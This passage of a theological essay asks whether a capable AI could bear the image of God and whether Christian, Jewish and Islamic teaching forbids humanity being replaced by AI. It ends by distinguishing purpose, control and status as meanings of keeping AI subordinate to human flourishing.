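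Dorobantu argues that human-level AI would challenge the functional reading. Theologians adopted this reading partly because they could still hold it after Darwin. No other animal has anything like our power over the planet, and people could take that power as a sign of a special calling, but human-level AI would remove that sign. If robots became better than people at ruling the world, he asks, shouldn't they count as better representatives of God, and perhaps as more in his image than we are? He doesn't think humans have set a high standard, citing the suffering of animals on industrial farms and the heating of the atmosphere, and he thinks a superintelligence could, at least in theory, do better.

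This argument implies that the capable machine bears the image, since it has run its country better than any human government. But the argument treats the image as a matter of performance, whereas an office depends on appointment. A tourist who knows more about France than the British ambassador is still not the ambassador, because nobody appointed her. Middleton's definition includes the word "authorised", and on his account the authority comes from God. A believer can therefore exclude the machine, however well it governs, by adding that God gave the office only to human beings. Theologians call this kind of choice divine election.

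The premise about election is natural for readers of Genesis, where God gives dominion to the humans he has just made. But it is an additional premise, because facts about competence can neither establish nor refute it. It also leaves a question about delegation, since ambassadors employ staff and people already let machines do much of their governing. A capable machine might then hold borrowed authority, which its human employers could take back. Whether the office gives people a duty to keep that control is a separate question from whether the machine shares the image.

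Another possible test is having a body. Middleton concludes that this is at least necessary for being God's image, because the Hebrew word for "image", *tselem*, can also mean an idol, a visible and solid object that represents a god. This would exclude a program that exists only as files spread across several data centres, but engineers could meet the condition by giving the program a robot body. The comparison with idols also slightly helps the case for machines. Idols and royal statues were manufactured, so being built cannot by itself stop a thing from being an image. Their status as images depended on whom they represented and who had set them up.

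Dorobantu's own defence of the functional reading enlarges the task. He borrows from Dumitru Stăniloae, a Romanian Orthodox theologian, who taught that humans have a priestly vocation to raise the whole world towards God, so that God and humanity can meet in it freely. Some futurists also think the universe has a spiritual destiny of a sort, in which machines will fill it with intelligence and humans only help bring those machines into being. Dorobantu answers that information is not spirit, and that a universe full of computation would have no purpose without the love between God and his creatures. He compares the final state of such a universe to the heat death that physicists describe, in which nothing more can happen.

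His answer gives humans a job that good administration cannot accomplish, but it defines that job as part of a loving relationship with God. The functional reading then depends on the relational one, which Dorobantu says is also being challenged.

### If the image is a relationship

According to Barth, the image consists in humans being God's counterpart, beings whom God can address and who can answer, and not in anything that a human being "is or does". Barth took the plural in "Let us make" as a sign of the Trinity, in which one divine person can call and another respond, and he saw the same pattern in the creation of humans as male and female. Herzfeld explains that the image is then the relationship itself, not the capacity for one, so nobody possesses it alone.

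Barth also gave four criteria for an authentic relationship: we look the other person in the eye, speak and listen, help, and do it gladly. Herzfeld later used these criteria to judge friendships on social media. The capable machine speaks and listens better than anyone, and it gives a lot of help. With a robot body, it could also turn its face to the other person. Gladness is harder, because the machine would have to feel something.

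Herzfeld thinks this is where machines fail. In an interview with Commonweal, she said that a full encounter requires consciousness. She thinks a computer imitating human responses would be lacking in the same way as sociopaths, who feel little empathy but are skilled at noticing emotional cues and giving the proper response. The book *The Artifice of Intelligence* (Herzfeld and Peters 2023) discusses at length whether people can have authentic relationships with an AI.

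Dorobantu finds her reply natural but doubts that anyone can show that it is right, because no convincing scientific theory explains why some things are conscious and others are not. From a purely scientific point of view, a brain may merely follow biological algorithms, so the fact that a machine follows algorithms doesn't rule out machine consciousness. He thinks it unwise to declare that machines will never be selves, and expects that a robot claiming to suffer, to be in love or to believe in God would present theologians with a very difficult problem.

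He therefore offers a different defence, that AI may reach human ability without becoming humanlike. A robot would have different senses, different access to its own memories and a different experience of time, so it would also want different things. Human relationships depend on vulnerability. We need one another because we are weak and will die, and we cannot love anyone without risking hurt. An AI with backup copies on several computers would risk very little. Dorobantu also expects AI to make decisions by cold calculation, whereas falling in love is not calculated. Christians believe that God himself became vulnerable in Jesus and died on a cross, so Dorobantu concludes that people resemble God when they are loving and weak rather than mighty.

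Some of this is out of date. "Cold calculation" is a good description of a chess program but a poor one of a chatbot that learned to talk from an enormous amount of human writing. Dorobantu's *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike* treats the areas where AI was struggling to imitate people as clues to what makes humans distinctive, but AI no longer struggles with conversation. Vulnerability is also partly a design choice, because engineers could build a machine with one body and no backups, which would then have as much to lose as we do.

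Whether a machine could bear God's image would remain an open question even if he is right that machines will always be strange company for humans. The relationship that matters most to Barth is the one with God, and Christians already believe that God has relationships with beings utterly unlike himself. *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* (Amo Usanos and Farrugia, 2026) quotes the theologian Ted Peters, who writes that humans bear the image because God has promised them an everlasting relationship, and so we cannot rely on any innate quality to distinguish us from "artificially constructed creatures". On his account, the machine lacks the image if God has made it no such promise, which again makes the image a matter of divine election.

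Theologians who know the technology well have reached opposite conclusions from this starting point. Dorobantu (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions*, contrasts Herzfeld with Anne Foerst, who also combines theology with computer science. Herzfeld thinks that people build AI because they have lost touch with God and long for someone to relate to, and that the attempt will fail. Foerst sees building AI as an expression of the creativity that belongs to the image. She is willing to give up the claim that the image makes humans different in kind from animals or machines, and thinks that human-level AI might finally cure us of wanting to make that claim.

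### If the image is Christ

Kilner begins from the New Testament, where Paul calls Christ "the image of the invisible God" (Colossians 1:15). Dallas Theological Seminary's review of his book *Dignity and Destiny* quotes his summary, in which Christ is the image and God first creates people and later renews them according to it. For Kilner, being in the image involves a special connection with God and a reflection of God's character. Every human being has the connection now, and Kilner bases human dignity on it. He bases human destiny on the reflection, which God intends for everyone but only some will attain.

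Kilner denies that sin has damaged the image. In his view, sin has damaged people, who need God to renew them, but it has not damaged Christ or people's status as created according to Christ. In another review of *Dignity and Destiny*, Heidelberger (2017) notes that Kilner disagrees here with many theologians, including Barth, who once wrote that humanity had lost the image altogether. Kilner also traces Barth's idea of the image as a relationship to the philosopher Martin Buber rather than to the Bible, though Kilner admits that he is not immune to outside influences himself.

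The general approach is much older than Kilner. Okeke describes how Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, taught that Christ is the true image and that people could not properly understand their own creation in God's image until God became human. Moore says more simply that the New Testament defines the image as a "who", not a "what" or a "how".

On the Christological reading, a machine would not gain the image of God by reasoning, governing or consoling better than anyone alive. Christians believe that in Jesus God took on human flesh, with a human mother, hunger and death, and so joined himself to human beings, not to machines. This reading includes a reason to treat humans differently from machines, whereas the other three have to get one from elsewhere.

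It still has a borderline case. Nearly twenty years ago, when Moore taught ethics at a Baptist seminary, he set his students an exam question about a boy called Aiden, a manufactured being with an AI mind in a body made of cloned human parts. Aiden attends a church's summer programme and asks how he can become a Christian, and the students had to say whether the pastor should tell him that Christ died for him. Moore wanted to see how they reasoned and does not report a correct answer. If human flesh connects a person with Christ, Aiden seems to qualify and the capable machine does not. If the connection depends on descent from other humans, or on a soul, his case is less clear.

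Dorobantu discusses a possible challenge to this exclusion, a thought experiment by the philosopher Rajesh Sampath in which an intelligent robot reads the New Testament as if it were about robots. The robot interprets Christ as a divine program, and his death and resurrection as the program being switched off and on again. Dorobantu finds this reading faithful to the letter of Christian doctrine but not to its spirit. His judgment seems fair, since the Christ of the Gospels had a body.

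The four readings give different answers about the capable machine, and some of them exclude it only with help:

| Reading | Does the machine bear the image? | Premise that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Yes, if it really reasons | It has no soul, or no inner experience |
| Functional | Yes, if the image is governing well | God appointed humans and nobody else |
| Relational | Possibly, if it can love and God relates to it | It is not conscious, or God has not called it |
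| Christological | No, unless it could share human nature | None beyond the belief that God became human |

For a coalition, the Christological reading has an obvious drawback. It gives the clearest answer, but Jews and Muslims cannot accept its central claim.

### Disability and the image as a gift

A man may have an intellectual disability so severe that he will never speak, plan a day or recognise his sister. He seems to have little of the image of God if it is reason, and none if it is the work of ruling the earth or the ability to take part in a conversation. A newborn baby and a woman in the last stage of dementia are in a similar position. Lumbreras reports that theologians of disability have made this objection to the functional reading, and it applies at least as strongly to the substantive one.

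Kilner thinks that people have suffered because Christians mistakenly identify the image with attributes. This leads them, he argues, to think that a person with weaker attributes has a damaged image, and that a more damaged image is worth less. His book describes how people have used such ideas to justify oppression and slavery. He reads the Bible as supporting the opposite conclusion. In an earlier article, *Humanity in God's Image* (Kilner, 2010), he describes the image as a special status that forbids killing or abusing a human being.

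The usual reply to the objection is that God gives the image to every human being as a gift, and nobody earns it by being intelligent, useful or sociable. Barth can say this because he denies that the image is anything we are or do. Kilner says it explicitly. Someone who holds the functional reading can say it too, if the image is the office rather than the performance of its duties, since a king who is an infant or gravely ill is still the king.

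This reply protects the disabled man completely. But look at what it does to the argument about machines:

1. If the image depended on a capacity, humans without that capacity would not have it.
2. Every human being has the image.
3. Therefore the image does not depend on any capacity that some humans lack.
4. Therefore the fact that a machine lacks such a capacity does not show that it lacks the image.

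Many common claims about AI conflict with the last step. People say that a chatbot does not truly understand, has no empathy, or cannot make moral choices. Pope Leo's encyclical similarly says that AI systems "do not understand what they produce". All of this may be true, and it may matter a great deal for deciding how far to trust these systems. But some human beings cannot understand, empathise or choose either, and believers rightly insist that they still bear the image. It would be inconsistent to say that lacking these capacities rules out the image in a machine but not in a human.

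Believers who call the image a gift also have a strong answer to the claim that superior intelligence gives AI a superior standing. If abilities don't earn the image, a machine can't earn it by proving theorems or running hospitals, however capable it becomes, and Faggella's ranking of minds by their power can't change anyone's standing. These believers have a weaker answer to someone who asks how they know that God has not given the image to machines as well.

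Genesis teaches that God made humans in his image, but this does not rule out his having made, or later making, other beings in it. In a passage that the Dallas Theological Seminary review quotes, Kilner himself holds that the Bible uses the doctrine only to affirm something good about human beings, which leaves the status of other beings open. A believer therefore needs a further reason to exclude machines, and there are at least three candidates.

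The simplest argument against machines having the image of God is that scripture names only one recipient on earth, humanity, and anyone who wants to add another should produce the evidence. This is a sensible burden of proof, and it justifies treating machines as lacking the image for now, but it doesn't show that they could never have it.

Descent gives a firmer boundary. In Genesis 5 the image passes from Adam to Seth by birth, and no machine has human parents in that sense. A rule based on ancestry includes the disabled man, the baby and the woman with dementia, and it excludes the capable machine whatever its abilities. Moravec would answer that AI systems are our children too, but the passage is about a man fathering a son and applies to software only very loosely, as a metaphor. The rule's weakness is that it looks like the speciesism Page accused Musk of, unless God's choice of a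 family gives ancestry a meaning that biology alone does not.

A third possibility is that only God can confer the image, which would rule out the indirect inheritance that Lumbreras considers. A person who receives a title from a king does not gain the power to grant titles, and Okeke's phrase *imago hominis* suggests that engineers pass on their own likeness. This is a good objection to the idea that developers could make an image-bearer by their own efforts, but it doesn't rule out God's choosing to give the image to something they had made. Parents make children, and believers do not think this prevents God from giving the image to each child.

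Xu (2026), in *The Imago Dei*, tries to consider the whole human being, body and mind, and tests the doctrine against AI that displays empathy. Such an account can explain why a disembodied program is unlike us, but it needs the same care with people whose bodies or minds do not work in the usual way.

Some clergy are prepared to give up the claim that only humans bear God's image. Kawuki Mukasa, a retired priest in Canada, argues in The Anglican that once other minds can reason, imagine and make moral decisions, humans may have to see themselves as "not the only bearers of divine image". He fears that a church which dismissed such minds for not being human would repeat the exclusions of slavery and colonialism. His argument assumes that reason and moral choice qualify a being to bear the image, so the disability objection applies to it. His historical warning is harder to dismiss, because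 people who denied others their full standing were often certain that God approved.

Theology may not decide the matter in practice. Dorobantu describes research by Laura Ammon and Randall Reed comparing the churches' sixteenth-century debates about Native Americans with recent ones about LGBT people. They found that theological arguments had surprisingly little influence on whom the churches accepted, and they expect the same if robots ever ask to join. If they are right, the belief that machines lack the image of God will be most secure in congregations whose members do not live and work closely with machines.

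### Jewish and Islamic counterparts

Jews read the same verses of Genesis, where the Hebrew for "image of God" is *tzelem Elohim*. Most of the four readings have Jewish versions, though these cannot appeal to the Trinity or to Christ. Saadya, a tenth-century rabbi, gave an early form of the royal reading, as Middleton notes, roughly a thousand years before Old Testament scholars settled on it. Maimonides, in the twelfth century, identified the image with intellect, so a capable machine raises the same difficulty for him as for Aquinas. Buber's account of meeting another person as a "Thou" rather than an object influenced Barth's relational reading.

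Jewish tradition gives at least equal support to the worth of each human life. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about the year 200, says that a human ruler stamps many coins with one seal and they all look alike, but God stamps every person with the seal of Adam and no two are the same. The same passage teaches that whoever destroys one life is treated as if they had destroyed a whole world. This would strongly support an objection to trading existing people for a larger number of happier machines.

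Rabbis have also discussed artificial people. In a Talmudic story, a sage named Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to him, gets no answer, and tells him to return to dust. Around 1700, Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi considered whether such a being, later known as a golem, could count towards the ten people needed for communal prayer. He decided that it could not. He applied the rule of descent, reading Genesis 9:6 as protecting a human being who forms inside another human being, and so argued that Zeira had not committed murder. But Rava's golem could not speak, so a rabbi who relied on Zeira's test of conversation would have to reach a different verdict on a machine that can converse.

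Islam has related ideas but not the same doctrine. No verse in the Qur'an states that God made humans in his image. A well-known saying attributed to the Prophet Muhammad states that God created Adam "in his image", but Muslim scholars have long disagreed about whom "his" refers to, partly because they are wary of likening God to a creature. Muslim arguments for human standing usually rest on two other ideas, honour (*karama*) and the office of vicegerent (*khalifa*).

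Honour comes closest to the idea of the image as a gift. In Qur'an 17:70, God says he has honoured the children of Adam and favoured them above many of those he created. The honour belongs to all of Adam's children, whatever their abilities, so it protects the disabled man. The verse also names a family, which makes it easier to exclude machines than the word "image" does. But it places humans above "many" creatures, not all, so it gives less support to the claim that nothing could ever equal or outrank us.

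Vicegerency resembles the functional reading. In Qur'an 2:30, God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalifa* (vicegerent) on earth. They object that humans will cause corruption and shed blood, and God responds by teaching Adam the names of things, which the angels do not know. Like Middleton's royal office, vicegerency is an appointment, and the angels' complaint shows that God did not appoint humans for their good behaviour. Being good at governing would therefore not make the capable machine a vicegerent.

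Vicegerency, however, is a weaker defence against succession than honour. The Arabic word can mean a successor as well as a deputy, and in Qur'an 10:14 God makes one generation successors to earlier ones to see how they will act, so they hold the position on trial. Qur'an 35:16 warns that God could, if he wished, remove humanity and bring a new creation, which allows that humans might one day be replaced. A Muslim can answer that this is God's decision and that no person or company may make it for him, but to show this he or she will need to argue from the limits of human authority as well as from human honour.

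## From human dignity to the claim that humanity must not be replaced

Pope Leo XIV made the clearest official religious statement against replacing humanity in *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed on 15 May 2026. In paragraph 126, he writes that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed".

In paragraphs 50–53, Leo argues from the image of God that everyone has ontological dignity, the worth a person has simply by existing, whatever their abilities or conduct. He discusses transhumanism and posthumanism in paragraphs 115–117. Ten days after the signing, Cardinal Fernández, the head of the Vatican's doctrinal office, presented the paragraphs that follow. In *Address by His Eminence Card. Victor Manuel Fernández*, Fernández (2026) describes posthumanists who think humanity has reached its expiry date and must give way to a new form of life that technology will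 supply.

Leo first answers them by defending human limits. He thinks people often flourish through their limitations, because weakness leaves room for compassion, and that anyone who abolished all pain would have to abolish love too. He then lists things that should make us proud to be human, including Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, Picasso's *Guernica*, the founding of the Red Cross, Nelson Mandela's choice to forgive, and the daily work of parents and nurses. He ends the list by saying that humanity must not be replaced.

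The list is moving, but it only illustrates human dignity, and it is a weaker argument than the paragraphs on dignity itself. A successionist can admire *Guernica* and expect an AI to paint something as good. He can also point out that humans bombed the town it is named after. Fernández acknowledges that our wounded humanity still murders children in illegal wars and enslaves people. He considers humanity magnificent despite this because every person has infinite dignity and never loses the God-given capacity for love.

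In paragraphs 127–128 Leo grants that people are right to want to be more than they are, but he thinks they become more through grace, God's free gift of a share in his own life. A person changed by grace remains the same person, as Francis of Assisi did when he gave up his old life. In succession, one population ends and a different one begins. The International Theological Commission, a panel of Catholic theologians, makes the same distinction in *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), published two months before the encyclical. The commission holds that salvation surpasses our humanity only by taking it up, purifying it and recreating it.

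Other Christians differ about this part. Woloschak, in *Orthodoxy, Magnifica Humanitas, and transhumanism*, recognises the Orthodox teaching of *theosis*, that people come to share in God's life. In an evangelical critique, *Pope Leo XIV's "Magnifica Humanitas"*, De Chirico (2026) objects that Leo has little sense of the tragedy of sin and treats the gospel as a process that perfects nature. They disagree about how God changes people, but neither position supports successionism.

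Grace explains why a Christian would not want to be replaced, but a believer needs a further argument to show that replacement is wrong. There are at least three such arguments, and people often treat them as one. The first appeals to the ban on killing, the second to the worth of each person, and the third to God's will that humankind continue.

### A peaceful extinction

One hard case separates them. Suppose that over the next two centuries people have fewer and fewer children. No government or AI has discouraged them. They have interesting work, good friends and excellent doctors, and most just don't want a baby. In 2240 the last human, a woman of 108, dies with the AI companions she has loved all her life at her bedside. The AIs are conscious and happy, and they go on to restore the rainforests, write operas and settle Mars.

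This resembles the extinction that Shiller recommends, except that nobody planned it. Nobody killed, forced or deceived anyone, and the children people chose not to have never existed, so they can't have been wronged. Many of us would still feel that something had gone badly wrong, and a believer who wants to claim that humanity must not be replaced under any circumstances has to be able to explain what it was.

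### The ban on killing

The simplest argument starts from Genesis 9:6:

1. God forbids the killing of human beings, because he made them in his image.
2. A violent AI takeover would kill human beings, or enslave the survivors.
3. Therefore nobody may bring about a violent AI takeover.

The verse mentions only bloodshed, so the point about slavery needs further support. The International Theological Commission provides it by teaching that a person can never rightly treat other people as objects to possess. The verse would still apply if the killer were a machine, because in the previous verse God demands an accounting for human blood even from animals, and because people would have built the machine.

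The ban also covers recklessness. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, asks what a follower of Thomas Aquinas should think about technologies that might wipe us out by accident. Aquinas held that a good action may have a foreseen but unintended bad side effect, as when someone fights off an attacker and the attacker dies, provided that the good is in proportion to the harm and the harmful action is necessary to achieve it. Riedener compares going on as we are to speeding through a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting. A developer who thinks an AI system might kill everyone therefore cannot excuse himself by saying that he only meant to cure cancer, if a slower and safer route would bring most of the benefits.

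Riedener adds that this is a strict duty, so a company could not make up for endangering humanity by giving generously to the poor. He notes that the duty also restricts those who defend humanity. If murdering an innocent scientist would lower the risk of extinction, a utilitarian would presumably have to approve, but a Thomist could not.

Most secular people would readily accept nearly all of this, because they already believe, without appealing to Genesis, that a massacre by robots would be wrong. But the argument doesn't answer the successionists who have thought hardest about the matter, such as Shiller, who also rules out force. It also doesn't apply to a peaceful extinction, which involves no bloodshed.

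The ban on killing and using people would apply if a company, because lonely customers paid more, had designed its AI companions to be so absorbing that people lost interest in one another. The company would have used those people merely as a means. A real decline in births might involve a good deal of this, so the ban may cover many cases that look voluntary.

### Worth that nothing can outweigh

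A successionist might accept that killing is bad and still count it as a cost, to set against the enormous value of the artificial lives that follow. Leo's language of dignity blocks this move:

1. Every human being has a worth that no amount of any other value can outweigh.
2. To destroy human beings for the sake of better artificial lives is to treat their worth as something that other value can outweigh.
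3. Therefore nobody may destroy human beings for the sake of better artificial lives.

Both Fernández and the International Theological Commission call this worth "infinite". Readers may take the word mathematically, so it is worth examining what that would imply.

A hypothetical island can support ten people, a hundred AI minds, or one person and the hundred AIs. Each human life contains 50 units of well-being, and each AI life contains 100. The table adds up the value on the island in three ways.

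| Who lives on the island | Everyone's worth is finite | Only human worth is infinite | Human and AI worth are both infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 humans | 500 | infinite | infinite |
| 100 AIs | 10,000 | 10,000 | infinite |
| 1 human and 100 AIs | 10,050 | infinite | infinite |

If everyone's worth is finite, the AIs outweigh the people twenty to one, and someone who only adds up well-being has a reason to clear the island of people. If only human worth is infinite, the people outweigh any finite number of AIs, even a trillion, because a finite sum is always smaller than an infinite one. Calling human worth infinite therefore gives believers the result they want.

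But the same arithmetic has a consequence they don't want. An island with one human has the same infinite total worth as an island with ten, so comparing totals gives no reason to object when nine of the ten disappear. If AIs also have infinite worth, the island of AIs has the same total too, and comparing totals gives no reason either to keep the humans or to replace them.

In some number systems, ten infinities are more than one, so losing nine of ten people would reduce total worth. But in these systems a hundred infinities are also more than ten. If AIs had infinite worth too, the successionist could again argue that replacing humans with a larger number of AIs would increase total worth.

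"Infinite" is better read as describing inviolability. An inviolable being is one whom nobody may kill or use merely as a means, even for a greater total good. This is a rule about how to treat someone, and applying it does not require adding up people's value. It forbids killing nine people to make room for AIs, because each of the nine has a claim against being killed. The killing would still be forbidden if the AIs were inviolable too, because a newcomer's right to life does not include a right to take someone else's. The Second Vatican Council taught that human beings are the only creatures on earth that God "willed for themselves", and the International Theological Commission repeats these words. On that view, people are not containers for well-being that one could swap for larger ones.

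Inviolability protects people who exist. A being's right not to be killed doesn't include a right to be followed by others of its kind. In the peaceful extinction, nobody sacrifices anyone for the sake of something else, and the last woman receives all the respect due to her until she dies.

The objection that a planet which once held infinite worth now holds only a finite amount depends on how we add up that worth. If we count everyone in history, the billions of people who have already lived make the total infinite whatever happens next. Most Christians also believe that the dead still exist in God's keeping, so their worth has not been lost. If we count only the people alive on earth at any one time, a single survivor would keep the total infinite, so this gives us no reason to object to a decline from eight billion people to one.

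Riedener gives another version, about humankind as a whole. A utilitarian, he says, sees only a difference of degree between flourishing societies and one lizard enjoying the sun. For Aquinas the difference is one of kind, because people are the only physical creatures made to know God, and without them nothing in the physical world would bear his image. This is a powerful objection to an empty planet, but it is much less clear that it applies to a planet full of AIs that compose operas and perhaps wonder about God, particularly since Aquinas located the image in the intellect. Riedener restricts his argument to extinctions in which no other intelligence replaces us. He ends by asking whether the cosmos might "become more valuable if inhabited by a more perfect form of reason", and leaves the question for another occasion.

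### God's will that humanity continue

The remaining argument is about God's purposes:

1. God wills that humankind continue on earth for as long as he gives it.
2. Human beings may not defeat what God wills.
3. If they all stopped having children, they would defeat it.
4. Therefore humanity must not let itself die out, even willingly and even if happy AIs would take its place.

This does condemn the peaceful extinction. The extinction wrongs God even though nobody wronged anybody else, and how much the AIs enjoy Mars doesn't change that. So the claim that replacement is always wrong depends on the first premise, which believers have supported by appealing to the command to multiply, God's covenant with Noah, and the Incarnation (the belief that God became human in Jesus).

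The command to multiply looks like the best evidence, but monks, nuns and Catholic priests have no children, and their Church honours them for it. In *Whether virginity is unlawful?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas considers the objection that avoiding procreation is like refusing to eat. He answers that eating is a duty of each person, because nobody can do it for them, whereas procreation is a duty of "the multitude", which can meet it while some of its members do something else. He compares this to an army, in which some soldiers stand guard, others carry the standards and others fight.

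In the peaceful extinction, everyone chooses a respectable life without children. Aquinas permits some people to remain celibate because others are having enough children, but here nobody is. He also has in mind people who give up sex to contemplate God, not people who forgo children for other pursuits, such as travel. On his account, humanity as a whole has failed in a duty, even though it would be hard to name an individual who broke it.

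Riedener builds on this. Aquinas thought that we learn God's plan for us partly from the inclinations he gave us, including the inclination to have and raise children. Riedener argues that a species that drove itself extinct would fail irreversibly. The failure would also be collective, since everyone would be involved, and comprehensive, since the dead can't flourish in any other way either. He thinks this should persuade even Christians who reject Aquinas's teachings on contraception and homosexuality, because they can still find it hard to reconcile natural law with a species that leaves no heirs. A successionist will say that the AIs are our heirs, but Aquinas was describing an inclination we share with other animals, to have babies, which making AIs doesn't satisfy.

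The rabbis of the Talmud went further and tied procreation to the image of God. In *Genesis 9:6-7*, the command "And you, be fruitful and multiply" immediately follows the ban on bloodshed. From this, according to My Jewish Learning's *Yevamot 63*, Rabbi Eliezer taught that someone who does not try to have children is like someone who sheds blood, and Rabbi Yaakov taught that it is as though he diminishes the divine image. If they are right, the image gives people a reason to have children as well as a reason not to kill, and a last generation that did not try to have children would have done something comparable to murder.

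The qualifier "as though" is important, however, because no rabbinic court tried the childless for homicide. The same passage also contains an exception. Ben Azzai agreed with both of his colleagues, and they pointed out that he had no children himself. He replied that his soul longed for the Torah, and that others could maintain the world. Maimonides later ruled that a person so absorbed in study commits no sin by not marrying. Ben Azzai's excuse, like that of Aquinas's celibates, depended on other people having children.

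A duty of this kind is hard to enforce. If ten thousand people of childbearing age were left and none of them wanted children, humanity would have a duty that no individual had to perform. Forcing women to give birth would use them merely as a means, which the argument from worth forbids. Believers could try to make parenthood easier and more attractive, and they could plead with people to have children. If everybody still declined, the argument would allow believers to call the result a collective sin but not to prevent it by force.

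Riedener also thinks that self-inflicted extinction would be a sin of pride, because it would claim God's authority over life and death on an astronomical scale. If ten billion people at a time lived hundred-year lives for another billion years, that would come to 100 million billion lives. The charge of pride fits a committee that decided humanity should end, or developers who overestimated their control of a dangerous machine. It fits the peaceful extinction badly, because each person there only declined to have children, as nuns do without usurping God's authority.

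Some of the most important figures in Christian theology provide stronger evidence against the first premise than its defenders usually admit. In *On the Good of Marriage*, Augustine responds to the worry that the human race would end if everyone gave up sex. He wishes everyone would, provided they did it out of love and sincere faith, because the City of God would fill up sooner and the end of the world would come faster. He appeals to the apostle Paul, who wished that everyone were unmarried like himself.

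Karl Barth came to a similar view for different reasons. *Karl Barth on childlessness* (Goroncy, 2008) quotes a long passage in which he finds "no general command, to continue the human race as such" in the New Testament. Barth describes parenthood as one of life's great joys. But he thinks everything depended on Christ's birth, which has already happened, and so "no one now has to be conceived and born".

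Martin Luther valued children highly but did not read the verse as a command. A chapter titled *Martin Luther*, in a book on Christian attitudes to fertility, quotes his view that God does not command people to multiply but creates them so that they must. He thought people could no more resist this than choose their sex. The peaceful extinction would prove him wrong about that, but on his account nobody would have disobeyed a command, so it isn't clear what he could object to.

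None of these writers imagined another kind of mind taking humanity's place. Augustine and Barth expected human history to end because God's kingdom was coming. People who stop having children because life is pleasant without them don't meet Augustine's condition of sincere faith. Still, a Christian who follows Augustine or Barth cannot say that the Bible simply commands humanity to continue.

The covenant with Noah doesn't settle the matter. After the Flood, God promises never again to destroy all life with a flood. This suggests that he wants life to continue, but the promise covers only floods and gives people no instructions. Riedener observes that the Bible contains many more passages about a terrible end, several involving war between nations, than about a long and glorious future.

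The Incarnation gives Christians a reason to care about humankind in particular. The International Theological Commission teaches that Christ shared our nature, joined it to God's life and, by rising from the dead, gave it an eternal future. It would be strange to believe this and still regard human beings as an early version to be replaced. But Barth drew the opposite practical conclusion from the same doctrine. He reasoned that human nature is already safe with God in the risen Christ, so its survival does not depend on anyone having another child.

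The argument that God wills humanity to continue is therefore strongest for Jews who count procreation among the commandments and for Catholics who accept natural law, and weaker for many Protestants. Secular people have no reason to accept it unless they hold some substitute belief, such as that humankind has its own role to fulfil. The argument also requires only that the species survive, and a few thousand people living contentedly on a reserve that AIs maintained would be enough for that. A believer who objected to this arrangement would have to appeal to the other half of Genesis 1:28, in which God tells human beings to rule.

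### The charge of speciesism

Larry Page's complaint about Elon Musk has some force here, because a believer protects human beings who can't speak or reason but seems ready to refuse the same protection to a machine that can do both.

Believers can reply that human worth comes from God, who made people in his image and called them into a relationship with him. Membership of the species only identifies who those people are. Similarly, if a will leaves a house to all of a woman's grandchildren, an executor who gives it to them isn't prejudiced against the neighbours and doesn't think the grandchildren are cleverer. This differs from the position of the philosopher Bernard Williams, who was not religious and defended a loyalty that human beings may feel towards each other because they are human.

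Anyone can claim that God prefers them, as slave owners did. Appealing to a God-given status is therefore respectable only if believers also say what the status is for. In Genesis, it comes with responsibilities to others, and a claim to special status that adds to a person's obligations would be an unusual kind of prejudice. The International Theological Commission calls its position "situated anthropocentrism". It holds that human beings have a unique and central value, but that their lives make no sense without other creatures, which are not there for them to exploit. In its view, people are stewards who must answer to God for how they treat the world.

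The document is less careful when it quotes the council's statement that human beings, by their interior qualities, "outstrip the whole sum of mere things". This is a comparison of traits, which is what Page's argument is designed for. If an AI had a rich inner life, it would no longer be a mere thing, and the believer would have to explain why its interior qualities counted for less than a human's.

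David Clough, a British theologian who writes about animals, thinks theologians should stop defining human beings by whatever supposedly separates them from other animals. In *Not a Not-Animal* (Clough, 2013), he calls this habit poor theological method and says it depends on inaccurate pictures of both humans and other animals. He would begin instead with humanity's relationship with God, and remember that human beings are animals and creatures too. This doesn't lower anyone's dignity, just as a child doesn't matter less to her parents when they discover that chimpanzees can also use tools.

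The same criticism applies to defining human beings by whatever computers can't yet do.

The best religious answer to Page, I think many believers would agree, separates two claims that he ran together: that every human being is inviolable, and that nothing else is. Only the second could be speciesist, and a person can refuse to be replaced without asserting it. Similarly, a family that refuses to leave its home so that a happier and more talented family can move in is only denying that being better would give the newcomers a right to the house. It isn't claiming to be better than they are.

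### Whether the argument needs human uniqueness

The ban on killing doesn't require human beings to be unique. It would be just as wrong to murder a woman if angels, dolphins and some computers were also made in God's image. The argument from worth doesn't require uniqueness either, once we take worth to mean inviolability rather than an infinite quantity that can be added up.

More surprisingly, the argument from God's will doesn't require denying AI systems moral standing either. A few verses before God tells human beings to be fruitful and multiply, he says the same to the fish and the birds. He can want humankind to continue and want other creatures to continue too, much as a parent can want each of several children to thrive. A believer could therefore accept that some AI systems had full moral standing, welcome them as neighbours, and still hold that people must not die out to make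 way for them.

Basing the religious case on inviolability rather than uniqueness should make it more durable. Every new sign of understanding or feeling in a machine would threaten a case based on uniqueness, and believers would have a motive to ignore such signs. The case from inviolability doesn't require machines to lack understanding or feeling. It is also easier to share, because a secular ally who thinks a machine might one day be conscious can agree that people are inviolable without first settling what machines are.

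Some believers will be unwilling to give up human uniqueness. Fernández insists that God directly creates the spiritual dimension of each person and that no technological system can reproduce it. Giving up uniqueness would also make some practical decisions harder. Suppose an engineer at a power station can supply either a city's hospitals or the computers on which a million AI minds depend. If only the patients are inviolable, she should supply the hospitals. If the AIs are inviolable too, she may not treat them as equipment, and she cannot decide whom to save by appealing to the image of God or the infinite worth of each patient.

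## Three meanings of keeping AI subordinate to human flourishing

People can mean three different things when they say that AI must stay subordinate to human flourishing:

- **Purpose:** AI should serve human good.
- **Control:** humans should keep authority over AI, including the power to correct it and switch it off.
- **Status:** AI should have no rights or standing that compete with human claims.

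Someone can meet some of these demands without meeting the others. A good mother serves her two-year-old's interests without taking orders from him. A secret police force may obey a dictator perfectly and do the public nothing but harm. A nurse works for her patients' good and follows her hospital's rules, but she has the same rights as her patients.

Companies conflate the demands as readily as churches do. In a statement of its approach, OpenAI promises to build AI "in service of humanity", and a few sentences later says that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control", as if one implied the other. The doctrine of the image of God partly supports all three demands, but each needs a different extra premise, and some of those premises are much easier to defend than others.

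### The Rome statement and an earlier evangelical one

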